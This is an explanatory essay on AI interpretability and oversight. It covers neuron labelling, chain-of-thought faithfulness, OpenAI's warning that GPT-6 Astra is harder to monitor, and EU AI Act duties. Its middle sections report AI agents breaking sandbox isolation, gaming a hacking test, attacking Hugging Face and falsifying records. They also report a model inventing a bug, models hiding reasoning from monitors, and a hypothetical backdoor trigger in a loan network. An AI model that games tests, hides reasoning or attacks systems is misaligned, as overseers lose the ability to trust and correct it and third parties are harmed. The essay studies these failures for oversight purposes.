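| Estimate | Model | Units counted | What qualifies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
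| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | A label predicts about half the variation in the neuron's activation | 1.7% |
| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | 500 random neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | One main job | About 90% |

A random sample of 500 has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so luck cannot explain the rise from 1.7% to 70%. Better tools surely explain part of it, since an AI can now examine a neuron far more thoroughly than GPT-4 could in 2023. But the test also became easier. In the 2023 project, GPT-4 wrote a label for each neuron, then used it to guess how active the neuron would be on each word of a passage. "Sailing" could be a neuron's one main meaning and still give GPT-4 little help in guessing whether the neuron responds more to "mast" or to "harbour". The result depended heavily on the test even within the 2023 project, where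 the share of neurons that passed fell from 1.7% to 0.2% when the researchers used only passages chosen at random.

### The objections to Cammarata's essay

Some readers were ecstatic, including an OpenAI employee who posts as roon and thought people might remember the essay "as a major moment in scientific history". Most interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic. Newsroom America reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch, which does not make the underlying problems any easier. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could kill everyone, disputed the essay with a parable. Mowshowitz thinks the essay slightly lowered Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger.

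Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and worked out how the modular addition network adds, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture". He objected, among other things, that several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic and that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. This is a serious problem for recursive generalization, because a determined reader can find a chain of associations between almost any two meanings. The step from "diy" to "do it yourself" is reasonable in hindsight, but nobody who had seen the neuron respond to "iy" would have predicted it.

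Some of the connections are much harder to dismiss. Cammarata found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali and to encoded web addresses that looked like gibberish. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the addresses, translated the Bengali, and found "pr" words in both. Anyone can check this connection, and it would be an odd coincidence if the neuron had grouped these inputs at random.

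Researchers could measure how much of the 90% comes from generous interpretation. They could shuffle together passages that activate two different neurons, then use the same auditing tool to test whether the mixture has one main job. If the result was often positive, the tool's results for real neurons would mean little. This test would serve the same purpose as running a labelling method on a network with random weights.

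Nanda also objects that researchers could know what each neuron does without knowing what several do together. In the Hindustan Times's deliberately silly example, a neuron that recognises pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it is active at the same time as one that represents socks. The neurons of GPT-2 XL alone make about 47 billion pairs, and nobody can check them all. Cammarata acknowledges that how much combinations matter is an open question. He argues that the work gets easier as it goes on, as in a crossword, because each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours can be doing.

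*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* gives a reason why there may be no single best way to describe a model's parts. Bushnaq imagines a model that represents a thousand animals using fifty attributes, such as size and furriness. Some of its circuits look up facts about elephants, and others work out that a furry animal in the room is bad for people with allergies. If researchers describe the model in terms of animals, the elephant circuit is simple, but the allergy circuit has small connections to all thousand animals. If they use attributes instead, the allergy circuit is simple, but the elephant circuit has about fifty connections. The model uses both animals and attributes, so either description makes some of its circuits look complicated. Bushnaq was writing about autoencoder features, but the same thing could happen with neurons.

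Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. When MIT Technology Review reported on it on 19 October, he and his colleagues had not yet published the technical results on language models that would let others check the audit.

### Labelled parts and explained performance

Cammarata's figure is a share of the model's parts. Researchers can also measure how much of the model's performance an explanation accounts for. They run the model but replace its activations at some layer with the ones the explanation implies. For a sparse autoencoder, these are the weighted sum of its features. A larger drop in performance indicates a worse explanation.

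They usually measure performance by the model's loss. If *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, its loss is the average of −ln *p* over many words. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%, and a loss of 3 to about 5%. Many papers then report "loss recovered", which compares the explanation with no activations at all:

loss recovered = (*L*₀ − *L*₁) / (*L*₀ − *L*).

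Here *L* is the original model's loss, *L*₁ is its loss with the explanation in place, and *L*₀ is its loss when the researchers set the whole layer to zero. In a made-up example from the discussion of Bushnaq's post, these are 2, 3 and 13, so the explanation recovers 10/11 of the loss, or 91%.

That sounds excellent, but a model with an entire layer set to zero produces something close to random words, and almost any explanation does better than that. Bushnaq prefers to ask how much computation it would take to train a new model that performs as badly as the damaged one. According to a widely used formula from 2022, known as the Chinchilla scaling law, no model can get its loss below about 1.69, and the part above that shrinks in proportion to *C*^−0.154 as the training computation *C* grows. The original model is 0.31 above this floor and the damaged one 1.31, so the damaged one is worth

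(0.31 / 1.31)^(1/0.154) ≈ 0.00009

of the original's training, or about 0.009%. The same explanation of the same model therefore scores 91% by one measure and less than 0.01% by the other. The second figure is sensitive to the constants in the formula, and other estimates of them could change it several-fold.

Real autoencoders do better than this made-up one, at least when researchers insert only one. The best result Bushnaq knew of came from an autoencoder with 16 million features, which left GPT-4 performing like a model with a tenth of its training. He guessed that most autoencoders of the time left models with the equivalent of 1 to 10% of their training, or less. But explaining how a model gets from a question to an answer requires replacing several layers at once, which can do more damage. If four replacements each cut the equivalent training to a tenth, and these losses multiplied,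 the model would perform like one with 0.01% of its training.

Hilton's figure is easy to defend if he is applying something like ARC's standard for an explanation. That standard is unusually strict, and so far ARC has more or less met it only for tiny trained networks. Cammarata's 90% is compatible with Hilton's figure because a neuron's label can be correct and still be a poor guide to how active the neuron will be on a particular word, which is what the next layer uses. To score the labels, researchers would have to predict every neuron's activation from its label and run the model on those predictions. Even if every label was correct, predictions that captured only half of the variation at each layer might leave very little of the model's performance after dozens of layers.

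This measure is too harsh for some purposes. A model with a tenth of GPT-4's training is still capable, and an explanation that preserves that much performance might be useful. The measure is also a poor test of whether researchers have missed something dangerous. Bushnaq suggests that GPT-4 with 95% of its circuits destroyed might still get many of the most common predictions roughly right. An explanation of the loan network that omitted the Marigold trigger would score almost as well as one that included it.

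### Tracing one answer

Researchers can try to explain one of a model's answers instead of the whole model. In 2025, Anthropic published a method for this in two papers by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that contributed to an answer and how they affected one another.

1. The researchers train a replacement for the model's neurons, made of features that are easier to label.
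2. They run both versions on the same prompt. Wherever the replacement's activations differ from the original's, they add a correction, so that both give exactly the same output.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and discard the ones that made little difference.
4. They change some of the features' activations in the original model and check whether its answer changes as the graph implies.

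For example, researchers asked a version of Claude to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their graph of the model's computation had a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" and from there to "Austin". When they replaced the activations for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model had identified the state as a step toward naming the capital, which nobody could have learned from the correct answer alone.

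Other graphs produced surprising findings. Emmanuel Ameisen said in O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World* that a model often settles on its output several words ahead and chooses its next word to fit. Many people had assumed that a program that produces one word at a time could not plan.

Anthropic's researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a successful graph is incomplete. The corrections stand for whatever the features failed to capture, so a graph with large corrections leaves much of the answer unexplained. The method also takes as given which earlier words the model attends to, so a graph can't explain why the model attends to them. Someone with the Dallas graph understands fairly well why the model gave that one answer. They can reasonably guess that the model handles Houston the same way, but they would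 need another graph to be sure.

### A workspace inside Claude

On 6 July 2026, Anthropic published a paper about J-space, a part of Claude's activity that seems to hold the ideas the model is currently working with. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) describes the findings. J-space emerged during training without anybody designing it. It accounts for less than a tenth of the model's activity but seems to carry out most of its complicated reasoning. The model can hold a concept such as "Australia" or "leverage" there, reason with it, and report it if asked, long before the word appears in its output.

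The paper compares this to the global workspace in the psychologist Bernard Baars's theory of consciousness. In that theory, many specialised processes work in the brain unnoticed, and a person becomes conscious of whatever enters a common workspace that all of them can use. Headlines claimed that Claude might be becoming conscious, but people can use J-space to study the model whether or not it is.

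They read it with a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a system changes when somebody slightly changes each input. ZURB's *You can see inside the model now. You still can't trust it* explains that the lens picks out words the model is leaning towards saying soon, as well as the very next one. While Claude was doing a sum, the lens showed "21" and "42", which were intermediate results. (ZURB prints the sum as (4 + 7) × 2 + 7, which has neither number as a step. It may have been (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which has both.)

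Another of ZURB's examples matters more for oversight. Claude was told to find a bug in some code, failed, and began inventing one. At that point it wrote only that it would try a completely different tactic, but the lens showed "panic" and "fake". An overseer who saw those words would have had a reason to check the work before accepting it.

J-space is legible in much the same way as a well-labelled neuron. An overseer who sees the word "fake" there can learn what the model is processing, but not how the word came to be there or what the model will do next. The lens displays words, so it is presumably less useful for ideas that have no word. More than nine tenths of the model's activity lies outside J-space. If the loan network were a language model with a J-space, it might automatically approve anyone who named Marigold Holdings, without "Marigold" or "fraud" ever appearing in that space.

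### Full explanation or useful parts

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether to keep trying to understand whole models. In December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team would now work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, choose those that suit its skills, and judge progress by results. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published the same month, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the aim of fully understanding how networks work.

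The pragmatists' favourite example is the linear probe, which Nanda described to 80,000 Hours as simple and boring but effective. Astral Codex Ten explains it with three neurons whose average activations are 0.8, 0 and 0.35 when a model is processing text about cats. To check a new passage, a researcher multiplies each neuron's activation by its average and adds up the results. Activations of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.3 score about 0.67, which suggests the passage is about cats, while 0.1, 0.9 and 0 score only 0.08. The researcher doesn't need to know how the model recognises cats. A probe for deception can flag passages that score highly, and researchers can measure how often it is right on cases where they know the answer.

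But they need those cases to build the probe. A bank could make a good probe for the kinds of fraud it has already caught, but it couldn't make one for the Marigold trigger without examples of the trigger at work. The best argument for the ambitious aim is that a person who understood the whole loan network would find the trigger without having to suspect it. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* imagines other uses for such understanding, including a continuous scan of a model in use that would catch deception as it happened. Cammarata thinks aiming for the whole may even be easier than looking for deception alone, because "deception" is probably a loose name for many smaller mechanisms that researchers will recognise only after mapping what surrounds them.

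AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that the ambitious aim is impossible. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph short enough to keep in mind takes up less than a kilobyte, so an explanation of that length would have to be about a billion times shorter than the model. This is a strong argument against anyone grasping a large model all at once, but a weaker one against understanding it in pieces. No engineer keeps every part of an airliner in mind, but each can look up the part they need, and the plans show how the parts connect. For a language model, though, the plans might run to millions of pages, and people would need AI to search them.

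Pragmatists don't expect any one of their methods to be enough. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he wants a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence that a system is safe. How much confidence the portfolio adds depends on whether its methods fail in different cases. If three methods each miss a fifth of hidden aims, and their failures are independent, all three will miss a given aim less than 1% of the time. But if researchers tuned the methods on the same known examples of deception, an unfamiliar kind could get past all three.

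## Understanding a system by reading what it writes

Probes and attribution graphs require access to a model's activations, which few people outside the developer have, so overseers often have to rely on the text a model produces. They can learn different things from a model's reasoning, the records its agents leave after an incident, and a mathematical proof.

### Why written reasoning can be informative

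A standard transformer puts each word through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much computation it can do before it writes the next one. To solve a longer problem, it can write down an intermediate result and read it back later. Suppose a model multiplies 48 by 37 in its chain of thought, the working it writes before its answer. It writes that 48 × 30 is 1,440 and 48 × 7 is 336, and adds them to get 1,776. If the model relies on the written 1,440, a researcher who changes it to 1,450 should see the answer change to 1,786. If the answer stays at 1,776, the model got it some other way.

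Researchers at Anthropic made edits of this kind in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They found that models relied heavily on their written reasoning for some tasks and hardly at all for others. Written reasoning is faithful to the extent that it matches the process that produced the answer.

A chain of thought that leaves a lot out can still be useful to an overseer. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI agents, used simple methods to search models' chains of thought and caught the models cheating on its tests. To be useful for this, the text only had to mention the cheating. It also showed that the models had recognised that users didn't want them to cheat. Researchers use "monitorability" to mean how well a person or program can detect such behaviour from what a model writes.

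### How Claude explained adding 36 and 59

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at roughly 92, and the other worked out from the 6 and the 9 that the sum must end in 5. Together these give 95. If the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, for instance, 95 is the only whole number in that range that ends in 5.

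When the researchers also asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers had traced a different one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written and had to learn separately to do the addition itself, with nothing in its training to make the two match.

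The model's explanation and the traced one predict the same sums but different effects of interventions, like the two accounts of how the adding network reached 62. According to the traced account, if a researcher suppressed the estimate, the answer should still end in 5 but might be far too large or too small. The model's explanation doesn't predict this, because the school method it describes involves no estimate.

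The model wrote this explanation after its answer, without writing any working beforehand, so the example shows that it can misreport its own computation, not that chains of thought are usually wrong. People also misreport their own thinking. In an experiment that psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and tended to pick the pair on the far right. When asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings, and none mentioned the position.

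### Hints that models use without mentioning

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested chains of thought more directly in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average, so lack of space was not the reason.

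These rates make a mention much more informative than silence. Suppose that a hint decides half of a model's answers, and that the model mentions it in a quarter of those cases and never otherwise. A reader who sees the hint mentioned can be sure that it mattered. A reader who doesn't see it mentioned should lower the chance that it mattered only from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) ≈ 43%.

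However, a model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down, so these tests may make chains of thought look less useful than they are. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR used hints that took work to decode, and the models nearly always wrote that work out. An overseer can therefore expect to see more of a complicated plan than of a simple bias. An overseer could miss the Marigold trigger, because a model can recognise an employer's name without writing out any reasoning.

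### OpenAI's warning about GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it acknowledged that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When researchers told it to avoid detection in tests, it sometimes succeeded. The system card, quoted in The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*, describes monitorability as "significantly lower" across most lengths of output.

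OpenAI adds that the model mostly showed this ability when researchers asked for it, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. But that comparison is less reliable if the people and programs that look for violations rely on the chain of thought at all, because a model that writes less about its misbehaviour will be flagged less often even if it misbehaves just as much. Checking the model's actions reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the purpose of an action can be unclear. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model that don't depend on its chain of thought.

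Researchers had expected something like this. According to Gizmodo, Pachocki and several other OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called chains of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to watch over AI agents. One reason for the fragility is that a model's design can change. Astra uses looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers several times and so allow more computation before each word. A model that could do all of 48 × 37 this way would not need to write down the intermediate result, 1,440. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps at all. They didn't claim that looping had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

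### What investigators reconstructed after the Hugging Face attack

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did reason in words. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what was in the text they left. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had set up without permission.

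OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The test's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken into in the specified way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but on 8 July, one with an impossible task found a place where it could leave messages for the others and asked for help. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board.

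Within about four hours, the agents had found a way to work out the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. They could have submitted these flags and passed. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym, and they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would also read their transcripts to check how they had got the flag. OpenAI ran no such check. The agents spent days on projects to make a cheated flag look legitimate, and one of these projects led to the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 agents took part.

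The investigators understood the agents better after reading the text, because it revealed the agents' mistaken belief. Someone with only a log of the agents' actions would have been baffled, since an agent that wants to pass a test and has the right answer should submit it. An observer using Dennett's intentional stance would make the wrong prediction here unless they knew about that belief.

They also checked how complete their records were by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the agent that had written each one. They found the exact action for 93 and the probable or certain source of another six. From this, they estimated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of what happened on the board. The investigators still don't know why many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment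 early on 12 July.

### How they inferred a motive

OpenAI first said, in July, that the models behind the attack had suspected Hugging Face of holding solutions to ExploitGym and had searched for secret information to cheat with. That seems to fit what they took. Hugging Face reported that the only customer assets accessed were sets of solutions to ExploitGym and a similar test, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Wijk and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", and less by a wish to steal the answers.

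AI agents read the transcripts of 100 participants that joined during the busiest hour and tagged every motive that appeared in each participant's reasoning.

| Motive in the written reasoning | Participants (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
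| Carrying out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The gap between 97 and 89 is too small to support a conclusion. When the AI had to choose one main motive for each participant, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators warn that these two motives were often hard to tell apart and say they had no time to check the tags in detail.

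The agents' situation is a better argument for their conclusion. Many already had a correct flag and were confident that their task had no legitimate solution, so an answer key would have been of little use to them, but clues about how the scorer worked might have helped. The stolen solutions don't count against this, because an agent looking for such clues would have searched the same files.

The table omits any motive that the agents left out of their reasoning, and the experiments with hints show that models can leave out things that affect their answers. The obvious test would be to rerun the same agents and tell them that nobody would check how they got the flag. If they then submitted their flags and did not attack Hugging Face, their false belief was a cause of the attack. The investigators couldn't try this because they had no access to the unreleased model behind about 95% of the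 participants. The agreed scope also excluded how that model's training had led to such behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants inquiries into serious incidents to cover training too.

People can also accept the whole timeline and still disagree about what it means. Rao describes a dispute between people who see an early machine civilisation, with institutions and self-sacrifice, and security experts who see poorly isolated software and exposed passwords. Some agents did end their own runs to get information for the others, and wrote of "sacrifice" while doing it. But an OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained the agents to cooperate in certain cases. That training could explain the behaviour without any attachment to a group.

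### How sure the investigators were

The AI agents that did most of the reading for the investigators produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which was too much to check. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the participants in the attack. They made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The investigators saw no sign that the agents were lying, but doubted that they would have noticed if they were. In about 7% of the transcripts, the participants in the attack had also falsified parts of the record. The known cases were small, obvious experiments, and subtler ones would have been harder to find.

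The investigators' account changed a great deal as they worked. They began with about 80 transcripts and got most of the rest only on the last of three visits. "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was an agent's name, and a later agent that adopted it had been directing much of the cheating research. Until the last visit, the investigators thought the word referred to a stage of some project. Greenblatt writes that they lacked parts of the story they now consider key "until almost the end of our investigation".

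Their first search for deception had also missed the falsified records. They came across some examples in a later analysis and only then searched for more. Sloan makes the general point that people who have a language model read documents get answers to the questions they asked, but miss the new questions they would have thought of by reading the documents themselves.

Wijk and colleagues say they are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. Their timeline is more trustworthy than their account of the motive, because thousands of messages and actions support the timeline without anyone having to judge what the agents wanted.

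The attack peaked on 11 July, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. The investigators began work on 29 July and published on 26 August, so their findings played no part in stopping the attack. The findings can help developers prevent similar attacks, for example by removing impossible tasks. Greenblatt thinks this kind of investigation will get harder because AI agents' ability to pursue large unwanted projects is growing faster than people's ability to understand what the agents are doing. He also thinks it was lucky that these agents communicated and reasoned in ordinary language.

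### Proofs that nobody has to understand

People can be far more certain that a text is right when it is a mathematical proof. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, many of them with formal proofs in a language called Lean. A formal proof spells out every step so precisely that a computer can check it. Lean accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from an axiom, a definition or something already proved. If Lean accepts every step, the theorem is true given the axioms, whether or not anybody has read the proof. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors.

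People still have to read the theorem's statement to check that it means what they think it does. For natural numbers, for instance, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 because they can't be negative. Someone who forgets this can write a valid proof of the wrong statement. But a statement is usually much shorter than its proof.

A proof can be complete without explaining why the theorem is true. For example, *n*³ − *n* is divisible by 6 for every whole number *n*. To prove this, we only need to check the six possible remainders when *n* is divided by 6, because adding a multiple of 6 to *n* changes *n*³ − *n* by a multiple of 6. For *n* from 0 to 5, *n*³ − *n* equals 0, 0, 6, 24, 60 and 120. These are all divisible by 6, which proves the theorem, but a reader can verify each number without learning why it holds.

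Another proof begins by rewriting the expression:

*n*³ − *n* = (*n* − 1) × *n* × (*n* + 1).

These are three consecutive numbers, so one of them is divisible by 3 and at least one is even. This proof establishes the same theorem, but it also helps with related questions. For example, similar reasoning shows that the product of four consecutive numbers is divisible by 24. In Woodward's terms, a reader of this proof can say what would happen if things were different, while a reader of the first proof would have to start checking again.

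A long machine-written proof may resemble the list of remainders, but with thousands of steps instead of six. Lean accepts both kinds of proof because both are valid.

### What mathematicians want from a proof

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the Fields Medal-winning mathematician William Thurston explained why the difference matters. He thought mathematicians' job was to help people understand mathematics, not to meet "some abstract production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs".

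One of Thurston's examples was the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof. Thurston argued that few of them seriously doubted the result, and that their reaction showed "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof". A formal proof completed in 2005 removed any remaining doubt but did not satisfy that desire.

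Early in his career, Thurston quickly proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and wrote them up in a style that outsiders found hard to follow. Other mathematicians began to leave the field. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into teaching people how he thought about the subject, and proved fewer theorems as a result. A model that releases hundreds of manuscripts at once could discourage people in the same way in many fields, even if every proof is correct.

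Mathematicians' response to an earlier release shows what they look for beyond correctness. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released around the beginning of August 2026, presented ten results from an early version of Astra. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments, people used it to write them up, and it then produced the formal versions.

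Experts spent days on the nearly 250-page paper, and many grew frustrated, according to Scientific American. They found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Lean can check a proof without citations, but a mathematician trying to understand the result would learn a good deal from knowing that the main idea came from a paper they had already read.

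Formal checking can sometimes help people understand a proof. In 2020, the German mathematician Peter Scholze asked for volunteers to check one of his theorems in Lean, because the argument was too intricate for him to keep in his head. They finished the hardest part within about six months, and Scholze said the work had shown him what made the argument succeed. But the volunteers had to think through each step and question him about it, which nobody has to do when a model writes both the proof and the formal version.

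Readers also learn little from the proofs about the model that wrote them. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI didn't reveal how many other problems the model had tried and failed to solve. Somebody who mastered all ten results would know more mathematics, but could not tell how likely the model was to solve an eleventh problem or how it had found the first ten.

### Physics that no physicist can follow

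Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, expects that computers will, probably in the near future, produce solutions that physicists can no longer understand, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026). He considers this unacceptable because he thinks the whole goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles, and he calls it the "dystopia of future science".

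Some of Krenn's own work comes close to it. In 2025, he and two colleagues published dozens of computer-generated designs for gravitational-wave detectors, which measure tiny ripples in space. In simulations, the designs outperformed the best human designs, and the team invited other scientists to work out how they worked. An engineer could build such a detector and rely on it, but without knowing why it works, she would have to run another simulation to find out what happens if she moves a mirror.

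Krenn thinks new tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into chunks people can manage. That should work when a solution divides into parts with separate jobs, as a detector might. It is less promising when the parts all depend on one another, since a physicist could follow every chunk and still not see why the whole works. Teaching by example, which helped grandmasters learn some of AlphaZero's ideas, may not work in science, which has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles.

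### A plausible account, a reconstruction and a checked proof

Claude's explanation of how it does addition is easy to understand but false. A formal proof can be certainly correct even if nobody can understand it. The history of the Hugging Face attack falls between these two. People can follow it and most of it is probably true, but they had to correct it repeatedly and got it weeks too late to intervene. Readers who judge a text by how satisfying it feels will trust Claude's explanation most, although it is the only one of the three that its readers had reason to reject.

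They also fail in different ways. Suppose the bank's loan network were a language model and the bank hoped to catch the Marigold trigger by reading what it writes. The employer might never appear in the model's chain of thought. Investigators could probably reconstruct the fraud by noticing that the bad loans had an employer in common, but only after the bank had lost the money. A formal proof that the employer never affects a decision would rule out the trigger in advance, but nobody can yet prove this about a large network.

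## Which kind of understanding laws and safety claims need

Nobody can yet prove that a large network contains no trigger like the one in the loan network, so regulators and developers have to accept less than proof. Their texts often use the word "understand" without specifying how much less they accept.

### What the AI Act requires of a bank

Annex III of the European Union's AI Act lists assessing whether people are creditworthy as a high-risk use, so the Act covers Ana's bank. Article 13, in the European Commission's online edition, requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisations that use it, which the Act calls deployers, to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The supplier's instructions must give the system's accuracy and any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that could affect it. Most of this information describes how the system behaves, and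 some of it helps deployers predict when the system will do worse.

Interpreting an output can require little understanding. If the network gives Ana a score of 0.7, a loan officer has to know whether this means a 70% chance of default, a 70% chance of repayment or a place in a ranking, but may still have no idea how the network arrived at it. The instructions must cover the system's ability to help explain its outputs only "where applicable". A supplier who did not know about the Marigold trigger, and could not have foreseen it, could leave it out of the instructions and still comply.

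The European Commission's text of Article 14 says the people who oversee the system must be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of it, watch for anomalies and "unexpected performance", interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Knowing a system's capacities and limitations is again mostly a matter of description. But to notice unexpected performance, an overseer must have expected something else, so monitoring requires some ability to predict what the system will do. To override an output, she also has to judge that it is wrong. People often failed to do this even when they could see a pricing model's whole formula.

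The Commission's original proposal was stricter, requiring overseers to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations. *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* (2021), an attempt to put the proposal into practice, interpreted this at the technical level as engineers being able to describe accurately what the system can and cannot do. Even by that modest standard, the developers of a large language model could hardly claim to understand it fully, because they keep discovering new things it can do.

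"Properly" sets a standard that is easier to meet but no easier to test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses how hard it is to set a clear standard for effective oversight. The *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI regulator, says the European technical standard on the subject was still in development in December 2025.

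One of Article 14's strictest rules requires no understanding of the system. When a deployer uses AI to identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Those two people can compare the faces themselves without knowing how the system matched them. The law allows exceptions to this rule for policing and border control.

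Ana's own rights come from Article 86, as published by the European Commission. Someone who believes that a decision based on a high-risk system has harmed her can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". This is understanding-why for a single decision. The bank could comply by telling her that the officer relied mainly on the network's score and that her debts were high for her income, provided this was true. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. To do that, Ana would also need to know what would have changed the result.

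Article 86 is unlikely to expose the trigger, because the people who benefit from it get their loans and have no reason to complain.

Fleisher distinguishes three reasons why a system may be opaque to someone: its owner keeps it secret, the person lacks the technical knowledge to follow it, or not even its developers know why it does what it does. The three articles can do a lot about secrecy and jargon, but they cannot make a supplier pass on an explanation that nobody has.

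### When the duties apply

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties in Articles 13 and 14. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the Omnibus kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 for provisions without their own dates. Ana's right to an explanation therefore seems to start sixteen months before the law requires anyone at the bank to understand the network.

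That right may not apply to the bank's loan network. The rules on which systems count as high-risk are among the postponed ones, so the bank could argue that its network does not count as high-risk yet. The amended Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems that were already in use when the duties begin, unless somebody significantly changes the design afterwards. A literal reading could exempt an unchanged loan network altogether, although a court might disagree. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

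### What developers have promised

*The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, uses "understand" in several senses. Amodei writes that developers can't say precisely why a model chooses one word over another, can't predict harmful behaviour well enough to rule it out, and can find ways around the model's safeguards only by trying them. He hopes for the equivalent of an MRI scanner that would "fully reveal the inner workings" of a model.

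Anthropic's stated goal for 2027, that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems", is much narrower. Anthropic could reach it without a mechanistic explanation of any whole model, just as a scan can detect a tumour without explaining how the brain works. But if interpretability tools found 19 of a model's 20 flaws, they would have detected most of its problems even if the one they missed was a hidden aim, the problem people fear most. Outside experiments with planted flaws, nobody would know how many flaws there were to find.

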